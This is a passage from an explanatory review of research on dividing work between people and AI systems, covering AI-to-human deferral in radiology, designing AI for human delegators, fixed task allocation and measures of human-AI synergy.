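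Leibig and colleagues also propose a more cautious arrangement than the one they simulated. The AI would fill in a normal report for the radiologist to accept or change, and would warn her only if she had overlooked a case it had classified as suspicious. She would make the final decision on every examination, so the AI's role would be partly advisory. The simulation assumed that she would accept every normal report and every warning. Leibig and colleagues argue that any mistakes she corrected would improve the results further. But she might also reject some correct warnings.

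*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (2023) compared a system called CoDoC with a harder standard, the British practice of two readers and an arbiter. CoDoC learns when to use an existing AI's opinion and when to leave the case to the usual clinical process. In breast screening, it cut false alarms by 25% without missing more cancers and reduced clinicians' work by 66%. This test also used past cases, and Google DeepMind (2023), which developed CoDoC with Google Research, describes the settings as "hypothetical".

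Live use can test assumptions that a simulation has to make, such as that radiologists read just as carefully once the AI has removed most of the normal examinations. Screening programs have good reason to try it. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a paper on live use in Germany, describes a shortage of radiologists, who read hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of cancer. But if the radiologists in a live program can see the AI's findings, the program's results measure the effect of advice as well as of delegation.

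### Both directions on the same chest X-rays

The breast-screening studies don't show whether radiologists could have sorted the cases as well as the AI did. In *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses*, Farzaneh, Ansari and colleagues (2023) compared sorting by the AI with sorting by physicians, using 414 chest X-rays from 115 patients at one American hospital. The task was to recognize acute respiratory distress syndrome, a dangerous lung condition that doctors often miss. Nine physicians rated X-rays from 1 (confident it was absent) to 8 (confident it was present), and the researchers judged each physician against the combined ratings of the others.

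The researchers counted ratings of 4 or 5, and AI scores in the corresponding range, as unsure. They then replaced one party's unsure answers with the other party's answers.

| Arrangement | Accuracy | X-rays that physicians read |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians alone | 80.8% | 100% |
| Physicians first, AI where they were unsure | 82.4% | 100% |
| AI alone | 84.7% | 0% |
| AI first, physicians where it was unsure | 86.9% | 21% |
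| Weighted average of both | 87.1% | 100% |

As with the photographs in Cologne, dividing the work helped more when the AI decided who handled each item, and physicians who deferred to the AI did worse than the AI alone. The AI was unsure about 20.8% of the X-rays, and on those the physicians were right 70% of the time and the AI 60%. The physicians were unsure about only 5.6%, although the AI would have done better than they did on many more. Averaging everyone's ratings was slightly more accurate than letting the AI divide the work, but it required a physician to read every X-ray.

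The comparison is less decisive than the table suggests. With so few patients, the 95% confidence intervals for the two directions overlap (83.5% to 90.3% with the AI first, 78.1% to 86.2% with physicians first). No physician chose to delegate a case, and under the researchers' definition of "unsure," only a very small share of cases counted as deferred by physicians. Farzaneh and colleagues found that the AI was more accurate whenever physicians were less than highly confident, so a rule that had them defer more often would probably have narrowed the gap. Finding such a rule requires records of physicians' confidence and accuracy, the kind of information that supporters of letting the AI decide want a machine to use.

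### Records that go out of date

All of these methods depend on records of how well people have done, but people's performance changes over time. A rule based on last year's answers may send cases to a radiologist who is now tired, or keep them from one who has improved. New kinds of cases can also make the records misleading, even if the radiologist hasn't changed.

Mou and colleagues address the first problem with an AI that learns how a person's accuracy usually changes over a session and also considers whether her recent answers were right. They tested it by replaying 200 real answers from each of three people who had labelled photographs. Compared with a deferral rule that ignored time, it raised the combined accuracy by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though the last gain could be due to chance. The gain was also clear in a test on chest X-rays with a simulated radiologist whose accuracy declined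 over the day and the week, but they had exaggerated the decline to make the methods easier to tell apart.

Most of the improvement came from what the AI had learned in advance about the usual pattern of a session. Information about recent answers added at most 0.36 points when people followed that pattern, and only about half a point when a simulated person's accuracy suddenly dropped. The AI can use this information only if someone soon establishes the right answers. That is easy with photographs of cats, but in breast screening it can take two years or more to confirm that a woman was healthy.

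An AI that sorts the items also sees people's answers only on the items it defers, so if it stops sending work to someone it has judged unreliable, it will not detect when she recovers. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring a few items just to check on people, accepting some worse answers now for better information later. They also warn that employers could use the records to monitor individual workers.

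Their method doesn't address changes in the cases, because it assumes that the task stays the same. Some evidence on such changes comes from Leibig and colleagues, who tested their thresholds at two sites with different radiologists and patients from those in the training data. At the new sites, referral found 2.6 percentage points more of the cancers than a radiologist did, compared with 4.0 at the old ones, and it still cleared more of the healthy women. The rule therefore still worked at new sites, but the test didn't cover a new disease or a new type of scanner. In the Cologne experiments, a simple threshold also kept working when the researchers blurred the photographs.

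A single threshold needs only a rough estimate of people's average accuracy, so it relies on less information that can go out of date. But it would still send the doctor the melanomas that the AI recognizes better than she does. Learning to defer can avoid that mistake, but only while its records of her work are accurate.

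## The case for leaving the choice to people and building AI they can predict

An AI that sorts items may lack information that the person has. Greenwood and colleagues give the example of a driver who knows about a big sports event in the neighbourhood, while her self-driving car has no data about it.

People also already make this choice with many products. Someone with an AI agent for booking flights decides for each trip whether to use it. Greenwood and colleagues imagine that people never use it for business trips, which depend more on their employers' travel rules than on market data. The designer could then stop training the agent on business trips and make it better at personal ones. Supporters of human-to-AI delegation recommend this approach, in which people choose what to delegate and designers build AI that does well on those tasks.

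### The model

Greenwood and colleagues describe each situation by a set of yes-or-no features, such as whether a purchase is urgent. The person and the AI observe different sets of features, which may overlap. Situations that look the same to the person form one of her categories, and the AI's categories are formed the same way. The right answer in each situation is a number, such as the highest price worth paying for an item that day. The loss is the squared difference between the chosen number and the right one.

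Delegation then takes four steps:

1. The person observes which of her categories the situation belongs to.
2. She compares her own average loss over that category with the AI's, and delegates if the AI's is lower.
3. If she keeps the item, she chooses the average of the right answers in her category, which gives her the lowest expected loss.
4. If she delegates it, the AI observes which of its own categories the situation belongs to and gives the answer its designer chose for that category.

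Because she can't distinguish the situations within a category, she keeps or delegates all of them. If category $C$ comes up with probability $P(C)$, and $\ell_H(C)$ and $\ell_M(C)$ are the person's and the AI's average losses in it, their combined loss is

$$\sum_C P(C)\,\min\{\ell_H(C),\ \ell_M(C)\}.$$

The designer's task is to choose the AI's answers so that this sum is as small as possible.

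### Why the most accurate AI may not be the best delegate

Greenwood and colleagues illustrate the problem with a grid of 16 equally likely situations. The numbers in the grid can stand for the highest price worth paying in each situation. The person knows what kind of purchase she is making (the row), and the AI knows the state of the market (the column).

| Purchase | Market 1 | Market 2 | Market 3 | Market 4 | Person's loss | General AI's loss | Specialized AI's loss |
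|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 272 | 70 | 3.6 |
| B | 0 | 8 | 40 | 0 | 272 | 78 | 14.2 |
| C | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 590 | 1,048.9 |
| D | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 272 | 70 | 3.6 |
| Average | | | | | 204 | 202 | 267.6 |

The general AI is the most accurate one possible if it has to handle every purchase. It gives the column's average, which is 14, 12, 40 or 10. The person delegates purchases A, B and D to it and keeps C, where she is always right. Their combined loss is 54.5.

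The AI will never receive a C purchase, but those 40s still distort its answers. In market 4, for example, the right price is 0 for every purchase the person delegates, but the general AI offers 10. The specialized AI leaves row C out of its averages and offers 5.3, 2.7, 40 or 0. It would do much worse than the general AI if it worked alone, but she still delegates the same three kinds of purchase, and the combined loss falls to 5.3.

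The gap can be arbitrarily large. In a smaller example from the same paper, the person and the AI each observe one feature, and three of the four right answers are 0, 0 and 1. If the fourth is 100, the combined loss is about 613 with the general AI and 0.125 with the best delegate. Increasing the fourth answer raises the loss with the general AI without limit but doesn't change the loss with the best delegate.

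### Finding the best design

Greenwood and colleagues prove that designing the best delegate amounts to choosing which of the person's categories to build the AI for. If the designer chooses the best set, the person will delegate exactly those categories. The designer should leave the person the categories in which the right answer hardly varies, since she can handle those well without the AI's information. The designer should build the AI for categories that resemble one another, so that the AI's own information is enough to find the right answer.

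Choosing the set is hard because every added category changes the AI's answers in all the others. With 20 categories, there are more than a million possible sets. Greenwood and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-hard, so no method can solve every case quickly unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. They find fast methods for some special cases. One is when the right answer is the sum of two parts, one depending on what the person observes and the other on what the AI observes, and the two kinds of information are independent. Another is when the person or the AI has only a few features that the other lacks.

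A designer can also release a general AI, observe which categories people delegate, retrain it on those, and repeat until nothing changes. Each round improves the combined result or leaves it the same, but the process can stop at a design that is not the best. In simulations with simple additive problems, the process found the best design 39% of the time when the person and the AI each observed one feature, and 52% when each observed six. When it missed the best design, the loss was still usually close to the minimum if there were many features.

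A designer may also have other aims, such as getting people to use the AI as often as possible. Greenwood and colleagues show that the design that attracts the most delegation can be arbitrarily worse for the user than the best one. Leaving the choice to the person therefore doesn't guarantee that the product serves her. A company that built an AI to decide which items people handle could also be tempted to maximize the AI's use.

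### The model does not require a human delegator

The same mathematics applies if the AI delegates to the person, as Greenwood and colleagues acknowledge. In the shopping example, an AI that knows only the market would keep market 3, where the right price is always 40, and hand over the rest. If the person set the same prices as she does when working alone, the combined loss would be 57, barely worse than the 54.5 when she delegates to the general AI. If she also realized that she would never receive a purchase in market 3 and adjusted her prices, the loss would be 8, compared with 5.3 when she delegates to the specialized AI. Most of the improvement comes from one party adapting to how the work is divided, regardless of which party divides it.

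The case for adapting the AI is mainly practical. A designer can set the AI's answers in fine detail and change them in the next version, while people are much harder to retrain. Greenwood and colleagues make a similar point when they contrast AI delegates with human ones.

### Private information and the right to decide

Economists have long argued for leaving decisions to people who know the local circumstances. In 1945 Friedrich Hayek wrote that much of this knowledge is too scattered, or too hard to put into words, for a central planner to collect. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) models his argument using a company with a headquarters and local managers. A café manager who owns her store and ovens has more reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes, because she can still profit from that knowledge if she falls out with the franchise. As long as headquarters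 cannot acquire her knowledge, the whole business does better when she has control.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI weakens this argument by turning local knowledge into data that headquarters can copy. They expect people to keep an advantage in rare cases and in decisions that depend on reading faces and voices, but expect that advantage to shrink. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that AI could also give local decision-makers the kind of knowledge that headquarters has. With AI, a restaurant owner could forecast demand and manage stock as well as a large chain does, and would have less need for a headquarters.

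The right to decide also affects how much people try to find out. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) model an employer who gives the final say over a choice of projects to either an employee or an AI. The one without the final say can still report what it has learned. When the AI decides, the employee's findings matter only if the AI has found nothing, so she makes less effort, which Athey and colleagues compare to falling asleep at the wheel.

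Suppose the AI identifies the employer's favourite project half the time. The employee prefers another project, which is worth 90% as much to the employer, and she values the employer's favourite half as much as her own. If the burden of her work rises with the square of her effort, their equations imply that she learns what the projects are worth 75% of the time when she has the final say, and 50% of the time when the AI does. On average, the employer receives 80% of the favourite project's value if the employee decides and 72.5% if the AI decides. If she worked equally hard in both cases, the employer would do better with the AI deciding, so the whole advantage of letting her decide comes from her extra effort.

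The example also shows the limits of the argument. If the AI identified the favourite project at least 90% of the time, the employer should let it decide. With no AI, the employee would do all the work and the employer would receive 90%, more than in either arrangement with the unreliable AI. Athey and colleagues conclude that, to keep the employee working, an employer may sometimes prefer a less reliable AI, or even a biased one whose choices she dislikes.

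People with private information may also have different goals from their employers. In *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, the economist Ruqing Xu (2024) starts from a child protection service in Pennsylvania, where an algorithm scores reports of mistreatment. The service automatically accepts reports with very high scores and leaves the others to a social worker, who sees the score and has information about the family that the algorithm lacks.

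Suppose the service wants to investigate whenever the risk is above 30%, but the social worker finds investigations burdensome, so he starts one only above 50%. If the algorithm estimates the risk at 40%, and the social worker's knowledge would move it to either 20% or 70%, the service should let him decide, because it would agree with him in both cases. If his knowledge would move the risk only to 35% or 45%, he would never investigate, although the service always would. Xu proves that handing over a decision is worthwhile only when the person's information could lead to either action and the employer, with the same information, would make the same choice. A rule that a human must always decide can therefore make decisions worse.

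In Xu's model, however, the employer chooses which cases the social worker decides. Private information is a reason to have people decide some cases, but it supports letting them choose which ones only if they can tell better than the AI when their information matters.

### People who misjudge their categories

Greenwood and colleagues assume that a person knows, for each category, whether she or the AI does better, which she might learn from experience or from other users. Under that assumption, people who can delegate never do worse on average than the AI alone. In the Cologne study they did do worse, so the assumption failed there, though participants who knew only the AI's overall accuracy had little chance of knowing who did better in each category.

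In the shopping example, keeping too many purchases is a more serious mistake than delegating too many. Delegating C purchases by mistake adds more to the loss with the specialized AI than with the general one, but a person would have to delegate about 43% of them before the general AI became the better choice. If she kept four fifths of the purchases she should delegate, the combined loss would be about 164 with the specialized AI and 174 with the general one, so most of the specialized AI's advantage would be gone. The Cologne participants made this kind of mistake, keeping most of the photographs that people usually got wrong.

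Supporters can answer that designers should study how people choose. Greenwood and colleagues suggest adding a preference for control, or a dislike of algorithms, to the model, though they warn that their results may not hold after these changes. Designers could also try to improve people's choices through training or better displays. For language models, designers would need to know how people infer from one answer whether the model will get another question right, which is called the human generalization function.

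### When an update changes the AI's mistakes

A person who has learned where an AI is reliable can be misled when its designer replaces it with a new version. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who uses a system that is 95% accurate and has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The new version is 98% accurate, but its mistakes are on elderly patients, where she still trusts it.

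They tested this with online workers who inspected 150 imaginary objects with an AI called Marvin. For each object, a worker could accept Marvin's answer, which earned four cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong, or use an alternative that was always right but paid nothing. The workers saw Marvin's answers but could not check them before choosing, so the decision was close to delegation. Marvin was right 80% of the time and always failed on the same kind of object, such as blue squares. Workers could learn from the payments which kind it was.

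Halfway through, some workers received a new version that was right 85% of the time. Their earnings rose if it failed only on some of the objects the old version had got wrong, such as small blue squares. But when it failed on new kinds of objects, they earned less than workers who kept the less accurate old version, because they had to learn the AI's weaknesses again.

Ordinary retraining often causes such changes. Bansal and colleagues trained simple models to predict deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The second version was more accurate overall, but it got right only 40% of the cases that the first had got right. They propose penalizing the new version during training for mistakes the old one didn't make. A designer can usually avoid some of the new mistakes with little loss of accuracy, but avoiding nearly all of them reduces accuracy much more. *Personalization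 in Human-AI Teams* (Martinez, Gal and colleagues, 2020) reports that tailoring updates to individual users improved this trade-off by around 20% on average, and by up to 300% for some users.

### Giving up accuracy for predictability

Supporters accept that an AI built for a delegator may be less accurate on its own, but argue that its mistakes do no harm on items it never receives. Some evidence that designing for a partner can work comes from chess. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024) describes programs built to play alongside weaker partners in team versions of the game. These programs did better in that role than a top engine based on AlphaZero, although they were weaker at ordinary chess. The partners were also programs, so the result doesn't show that people would benefit.

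In *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020) tested giving up accuracy, using real data on loans, reoffending and hospital deaths. They simulated a person who accepts the AI's recommendation when its confidence is high enough and otherwise does the work herself. The AI is giving advice, since she sees its recommendation, but its accuracy again matters only on the items she leaves to it. A right decision earned one point, a wrong one lost a point, and doing the work herself subtracted half a point.

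In most of the tests, training the AI for the combined score raised the *expected* score, which gives the AI credit for the probability it assigns to the right answer. But the score from actual right and wrong decisions fell in all eight tests on the real data sets. For hospital deaths, a simple model lost only 0.4 percentage points of accuracy and the expected score rose from 0.694 to 0.760, but the actual score fell from 0.800 to 0.765. On one set of loan data, accuracy fell by almost 25 percentage points while the expected score rose by 0.013.

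Part of the problem was the method. In simplified versions of the data, an exhaustive search found designs with slightly higher actual scores for some of the tasks. Bansal and colleagues still argue that predictability can be worth a slight loss of accuracy, and they call for better training methods. Until those exist, a designer who gives up accuracy to make an AI easier for the delegator to predict needs to check that the person and the AI make better decisions together.

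## The case for fixing the division of labor in advance

A designer can also divide the work in advance by measuring how well people and the AI do on past items and assigning each kind of item to whoever handles it better. An insurer might find that its clerks correctly read 90% of handwritten claims and 92% of typed ones, while the AI correctly reads 70% of handwritten claims and 98% of typed ones. If half of the claims are handwritten, giving those to the clerks and the rest to the AI means 94% are read correctly, compared with 91% for the clerks alone and 84% for the AI alone.

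Nobody has to assess individual claims to apply this rule, so it works even if the clerks lack metaknowledge or distrust machines. The AI doesn't need reliable confidence scores either, so the rule could suit a model like GPT-5-mini, which lacked them in Xu and colleagues' test. The insurer can test the rule on old records and estimate how many clerks it will need. *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) proposes a similar approach, in which the task's characteristics determine the AI's role.

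The drawback is that the rule treats all items of a kind alike. The AI may correctly read some handwritten claims that the clerks get wrong, but the rule can't separate these from the rest. Dividing the claims into narrower kinds would help, but the insurer needs enough past claims of each kind to measure accuracy. Measuring an accuracy of about 80% to within three percentage points takes roughly 700 claims.

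### When to use a person, the AI or both

A plan made in advance can include joint work, in which a person sees the AI's answer before giving her own. In *Roles of Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Humans*, Fügener, Walzner and Gupta (2025) work out when joint work is better than leaving an item to the person or the AI alone. They call each item a task and distinguish two kinds of complementarity.

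Between-task complementarity is high when people and the AI find different items difficult. In the paper's example of low complementarity, a person's chance of being right is 0.1 plus 0.8 times the AI's, so on items the AI gets right 90% of the time, the person trails by only eight points. In an example of high complementarity, the person's chance is 0.4 plus 0.2 times the AI's, and the gap on the same items is 32 points. Larger gaps mean there is more to gain from giving each item entirely to whichever of the two is more likely to get it right.

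Within-task complementarity is high when a person who sees the AI's answer can tell whether to adopt it. Let $p_H$ and $p_A$ be the person's and the AI's chances of being right on an item. Let $g$ be the chance that good advice corrects her when she would have been wrong, and $b$ the chance that bad advice misleads her when she would have been right. Working with the AI, she is right with probability

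$$p_A\,[\,p_H + g(1-p_H)\,] \;+\; (1-p_A)\,(1-b)\,p_H.$$

The first term covers items on which the advice is right, and the second those on which it is wrong. To find the best arrangement, the designer compares the two parties' odds of being right, which are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

$$R = \frac{p_A/(1-p_A)}{p_H/(1-p_H)}.$$

Fügener, Walzner and Gupta prove that joint work beats the person alone when $R$ is above $b/g$, and that the AI alone beats joint work when $R$ is above $(1-b)/(1-g)$. If good advice corrects her 60% of the time ($g = 0.6$) and bad advice misleads her 20% of the time ($b = 0.2$), these limits are one third and two. For items that she gets right 60% of the time, joint work is then best if the AI is right between 33% and 75% of the time. Below that range she should work alone, and above it the AI should. If bad advice sways her as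 often as good advice does, joint work is never the best choice.

The formula treats a person's and an AI's mistakes on an item as unrelated, but the two often rely on the same evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models people who overlook this overlap and take the AI's recommendation as independent support for their own view. In the model, the amount of shared information helps determine whether working together makes decisions better or worse.

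### Dividing a limited amount of human time

People freed from easy items can work on hard ones, so the designer has to plan all the items together. For each item $i$, the designer chooses the number of people $n_i$ who will judge it and whether they see the AI's answer, which $w_i$ records. If $q_i(n_i, w_i)$ is the expected chance of a right answer and $B$ is the number of human judgements available, the problem is to

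$$\text{maximize } \sum_i q_i(n_i, w_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i \le B.$$

When $n_i$ is zero, the AI handles the item alone.

For photographs on which the AI is 95%, 55% and 30% confident, the lines that Fügener, Walzner and Gupta fitted to their experimental data give the following chances of a right answer.

| Photograph | AI alone | One person | One person with advice | Three people |
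|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95.0% | 73.5% | 94.3% | 81.5% |
| Middling | 55.0% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 69.5% |
| Hard | 30.0% | 53.3% | 46.2% | 62.0% |

A single human judgement should go to the hard photograph, where it adds 23 points. A second should go to the middling one, with the AI's advice. The average score is then 71.0%, compared with 68.4% when one person works with advice on each photograph, which takes three judgements. On the hard photograph, the advice is usually wrong and makes people do worse. With four judgements, three should go to the hard photograph, which raises the average to 73.9%.

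People may also have useful work outside the project. Fügener, Walzner and Gupta consider a case in which freeing a person adds ten points to the score on another task. In their illustration of low between-task complementarity, human accuracy follows the AI's so closely that a person never leads the AI by more than ten points, so no item is worth giving to a person working alone.

### The test on photographs

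The fitted lines come from an experiment in August 2019 with 458 workers on Mechanical Turk. One group of 146 classified 100 photographs alone, and another 160 did so after seeing the AI's recommended class. The remaining 152 also saw how certain the AI was. As in 2018, the AI was Inception v3, which classified 77 of the photographs correctly.

Fügener, Walzner and Gupta used the first two groups to estimate how well up to ten people would do on a photograph, with and without advice, given the AI's confidence. They then calculated the best way to divide the work and simulated it 10,000 times with the recorded answers. With an average of one human judgement available per photograph, the best plan left the 64 easiest photographs to the AI. It assigned the next 16 to one person each, with the AI's advice, and the 20 hardest to four or five people each, without advice. Joint work was therefore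 best where people and the AI were about equally likely to be right.

The next table shows each arrangement's gain, in percentage points, over one person classifying each photograph alone. The researchers also repeated the simulation on parts of the data where complementarity or the AI's relative ability was higher or lower.

| Data | AI alone | People with advice | Planned division |
|---|---|---|---|
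| Main analysis | 8.9 | 11.7 | 19.5 |
| Low between-task complementarity | 9.4 | 8.4 | 9.1 |
| High between-task complementarity | 8.3 | 15.1 | 24.0 |
| Low within-task complementarity | 9.5 | 9.3 | 17.5 |
| High within-task complementarity | 8.3 | 14.3 | 18.6 |
| AI weaker than people | −8.2 | 1.9 | 6.8 |
| AI stronger than people | 25.9 | 21.5 | 25.6 |

Planning helped most when different photographs were hard for people and for the AI. When the same ones were hard for both, or when the AI was much better than people, the plan did slightly worse than the AI alone. The lines only approximate what people can do, so a plan based on those lines can assign people photographs that the AI would have handled better.

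In the main analysis, 16.9 of the 19.5 points gained came from replacing people with the AI where it was better, and 3.0 came from moving the freed people to harder photographs. Joint work reduced the gain by 0.4 points. Telling people how certain the AI was made little difference, because they rejected more of its wrong answers but also slightly more of its right ones.

The planned division scored about 88%, compared with about 68% for one person per photograph. The much simpler threshold in the 2018 simulation reached 87.0% with somewhat more accurate participants. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from deciding which photographs the AI should keep, while advice and groups of people seem to add little.

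This is weaker evidence for fixed rules than it first appears. Fügener, Walzner and Gupta scored the plan on the same 100 photographs they had used to fit the lines, so they did not test whether measurements on past items carry over to new ones. They also sorted the photographs by the AI's confidence in each, so although a designer set the rule, the AI still had to score every item, much as it does when it delegates to people. A rule that did not use the AI's confidence, such as one that sorted photographs by subject, might do much worse.

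### A test with new people and new items

Agarwal and colleagues tested whether a designer can predict how well a division of work will perform before anyone uses it. In their fact-checking experiment, participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. The AI was GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, without internet access. The researchers calibrated its scores using the known answers.

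The method requires one measurement of people, $V(x)$, which is the chance that a person classifies a statement correctly after learning that the AI gives it a probability $x$ of being true. If the AI decides alone, it is right with probability $x$ or $1-x$, whichever is larger. Under the ideal rule, the AI should decide alone if that probability is above $V(x)$.

In July 2024, 1,501 participants each judged whether 30 statements were true, with an AI's estimate of the probability shown for each. They could search the web and earned 35 cents for each right answer. When the AI was completely unsure, they were right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for the AI. But when the AI rated a statement less than 33% or more than 69% likely to be true, they would have done better to follow it. Agarwal and colleagues attribute most of this loss to people's overconfidence in what they had found themselves.

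The researchers used these results to design several arrangements and predict their accuracy. In September 2024, they tested the predictions on new participants, each of whom judged eight statements under each of five arrangements. The researchers had registered the plan for this stage in August, with a target of 2,000 participants (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2024, *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration*).

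| Arrangement | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything, without the AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three AI ratings | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest without its help | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest and see its probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |

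All five predictions were within 1.6 points of the results. This is better evidence for planning in advance than the photograph simulation, because the participants were new and the researchers had fixed the rules beforehand. But the statements came from the same database, so the experiment didn't test the rules on a different kind of claim.

Agarwal and colleagues favour the last arrangement, which scored 1.6 points more than the AI alone. Showing people the AI's probability added only 0.2 points, which could be due to chance, and raised the average time they spent per statement from about 16 seconds to 20, counting the statements the AI decided. An employer paying for that time might prefer to divide the statements without showing the probability.

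A related study of radiologists by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz similarly concluded that cases are best assigned to either a radiologist or the AI, and rarely to both, unless radiologists can correct two mistakes. According to its abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), the radiologists gave too little weight to the AI's information and overlooked how much it overlapped with their own.

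### Function allocation before AI

Engineers were dividing work between people and machines long before modern AI, a practice known as function allocation. In 1951 a team led by the psychologist Paul Fitts, writing about air traffic control, listed what people did better, such as recognizing patterns and improvising, and what machines did better, such as calculation and repetitive work. Later researchers described up to ten levels of automation, from no computer help to a computer that acts without involving the person. They also pointed out that dividing a job creates new work, because people and machines have to coordinate. *Adaptive task sharing between humans and cobots* (Schmidbauer, 2022), a thesis on robots that work alongside people in factories, argues that the usual methods of allocation have made processes inflexible and left workers with monotonous jobs, fewer chances to learn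 and declining skills. Schmidbauer proposes a method that can change the division of work, for example when a different batch size makes another division cheaper.

### When the model improves

Fitts's team listed pattern recognition as a human strength, but by 2018 the image classifier in the Cologne experiment was more accurate than the average participant. Critics of fixed rules can reasonably object that AI now improves so quickly that a division of work may be out of date soon after a designer has measured how well people and the AI perform.

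Agarwal and colleagues calculated how two years of progress would change the best division of labor in their experiment. They replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model in mid-2026, and gave it web access. Both columns show predictions for the same 5,000 statements, based on the human answers from July 2024.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
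| Best division of work | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements given to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

A rule that people must always make the final decision would have raised accuracy slightly in 2024 but would now lower it by more than three points. Fixed lists of item types could become outdated even faster. Suppose a designer had permanently assigned people the types of statement on which GPT-4o was unsure. People judge about 64% of these statements correctly. If the new model judges 80% of them correctly, keeping the old list would lower overall accuracy by about seven points.

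A rule based on the AI's calibrated probability holds up better when the model changes. If people respond to a given probability as they did before, they should still handle statements between 33% and 69%, and the new model will place fewer statements in that range. The designer has to calibrate the new model's scores but doesn't need to repeat the human experiment. Remeasuring the AI therefore takes fairly little work, and a company should do it every time it changes models.

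These checks require accurate records, and accuracy matters more as the AI's mistakes become rarer. Agarwal and colleagues examined 20 of GPT-5.6 Sol's apparent mistakes and found that the recorded answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12. A designer who trusted such records would underestimate the model and might give people too much of the work.

The measurements of human performance also go out of date, though probably more slowly. Agarwal and colleagues cite surveys from around the time of their experiment in which fewer than 10% of users of the recruitment site said they frequently used AI there. People who now consult their own AI may do better than the 2024 participants. The statements that a stronger model still has trouble with may also be harder for people than those GPT-4o had trouble with, in which case the best division would gain even less than the table suggests.

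A company can check for this by giving staff a sample of the items on which the new model's confidence is low. Answers people gave without AI remain useful after the model changes, as long as the people and the items are still typical. Plans that include AI advice need more frequent tests of people, because a new model makes different mistakes and people may be better or worse at spotting them.

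## How the quality of delegation is measured

Supporters of all three arrangements appeal to accuracy, but an accuracy figure means little without another to compare it with. In the example with 100 items, the person would get 70 right alone and the AI would get 80, while the delegator with a rough sense of her own ability got 78. That score is good compared with the person's 70 but poor by two other standards, including the AI's 80.

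### Three standards

Let $H$ be the person's score alone, $A$ the AI's score alone, and $T$ the score of the two together. Vaccaro and colleagues call the result human augmentation when $T > H$, and human-AI synergy when $T > \max(H, A)$. In the example, the delegator and the AI together scored 8 points more than the person alone, which is augmentation, but 2 points less than the AI alone, so they did not achieve synergy.

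Augmentation is a sensible standard where law or ethics rules out leaving the work to an AI. An employer who is free to use the AI alone should require synergy, since a team without synergy does worse than one of its members.

Researchers usually identify the better party by comparing average scores, which makes synergy easier to reach. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, one clerk 60% and another 90%. The clerks average 75%, so the AI counts as the better party, and a team average of 82% looks like synergy. But if the AI replaced the first clerk and the second worked alone, the average would be 85%.

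The most demanding standard is a perfect division, which would score 94 in the example. If $P$ is that score, the share of the possible gain that a team achieves is

$$\frac{T - \max(H, A)}{P - \max(H, A)}.$$

For the delegator this is $-2/14$, or about −14%. If the starting point is instead her own score of 70, she gained 8 of a possible 24 points, or a third. Both figures are correct, so readers need to know the starting point before comparing such percentages.

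The score for a perfect division also includes lucky guesses. If a person and an AI both guess the answers to yes-or-no questions, each gets about half right, but at least one of them is right on about 75%. Nobody could know in advance whose guess to use. The gap between the actual score and the score for a perfect division is therefore an upper limit on what better delegation could add, and it overstates the possible gain most when there are few possible answers.

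### The pooled experiments

Most of the research meets one of the first two standards and fails the other. For their 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone searched 5,126 papers and found 74 that reported scores for people alone, the AI alone and the two together. These papers contained 106 experiments and 370 comparisons. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), the same researchers pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the first analysis.

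Both analyses use Hedges' $g$ to combine tests with different scales. This measure divides the difference between two average scores by how much participants' scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| People with AI, compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| The better of people and AI | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

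On average, people did better with an AI than without one, but worse than whichever of the two performed better alone. Small experiments reported larger gains over people working alone than large ones did, so that benefit may be overstated. The comparison with the better performer showed no clear sign of this problem.

The results varied widely around these averages. In Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis, people and AI together did better than either alone where people were better than the AI ($g = 0.46$), but worse than the AI alone where the AI was better ($g = -0.54$). The paper illustrates this with an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong that used the same design for several tasks. On photographs of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that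 people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to overrule the AI. If so, people are worst at deciding when to rely on the AI in the tasks where they most need its help. But the pattern comes from comparing different experiments and could have other causes.

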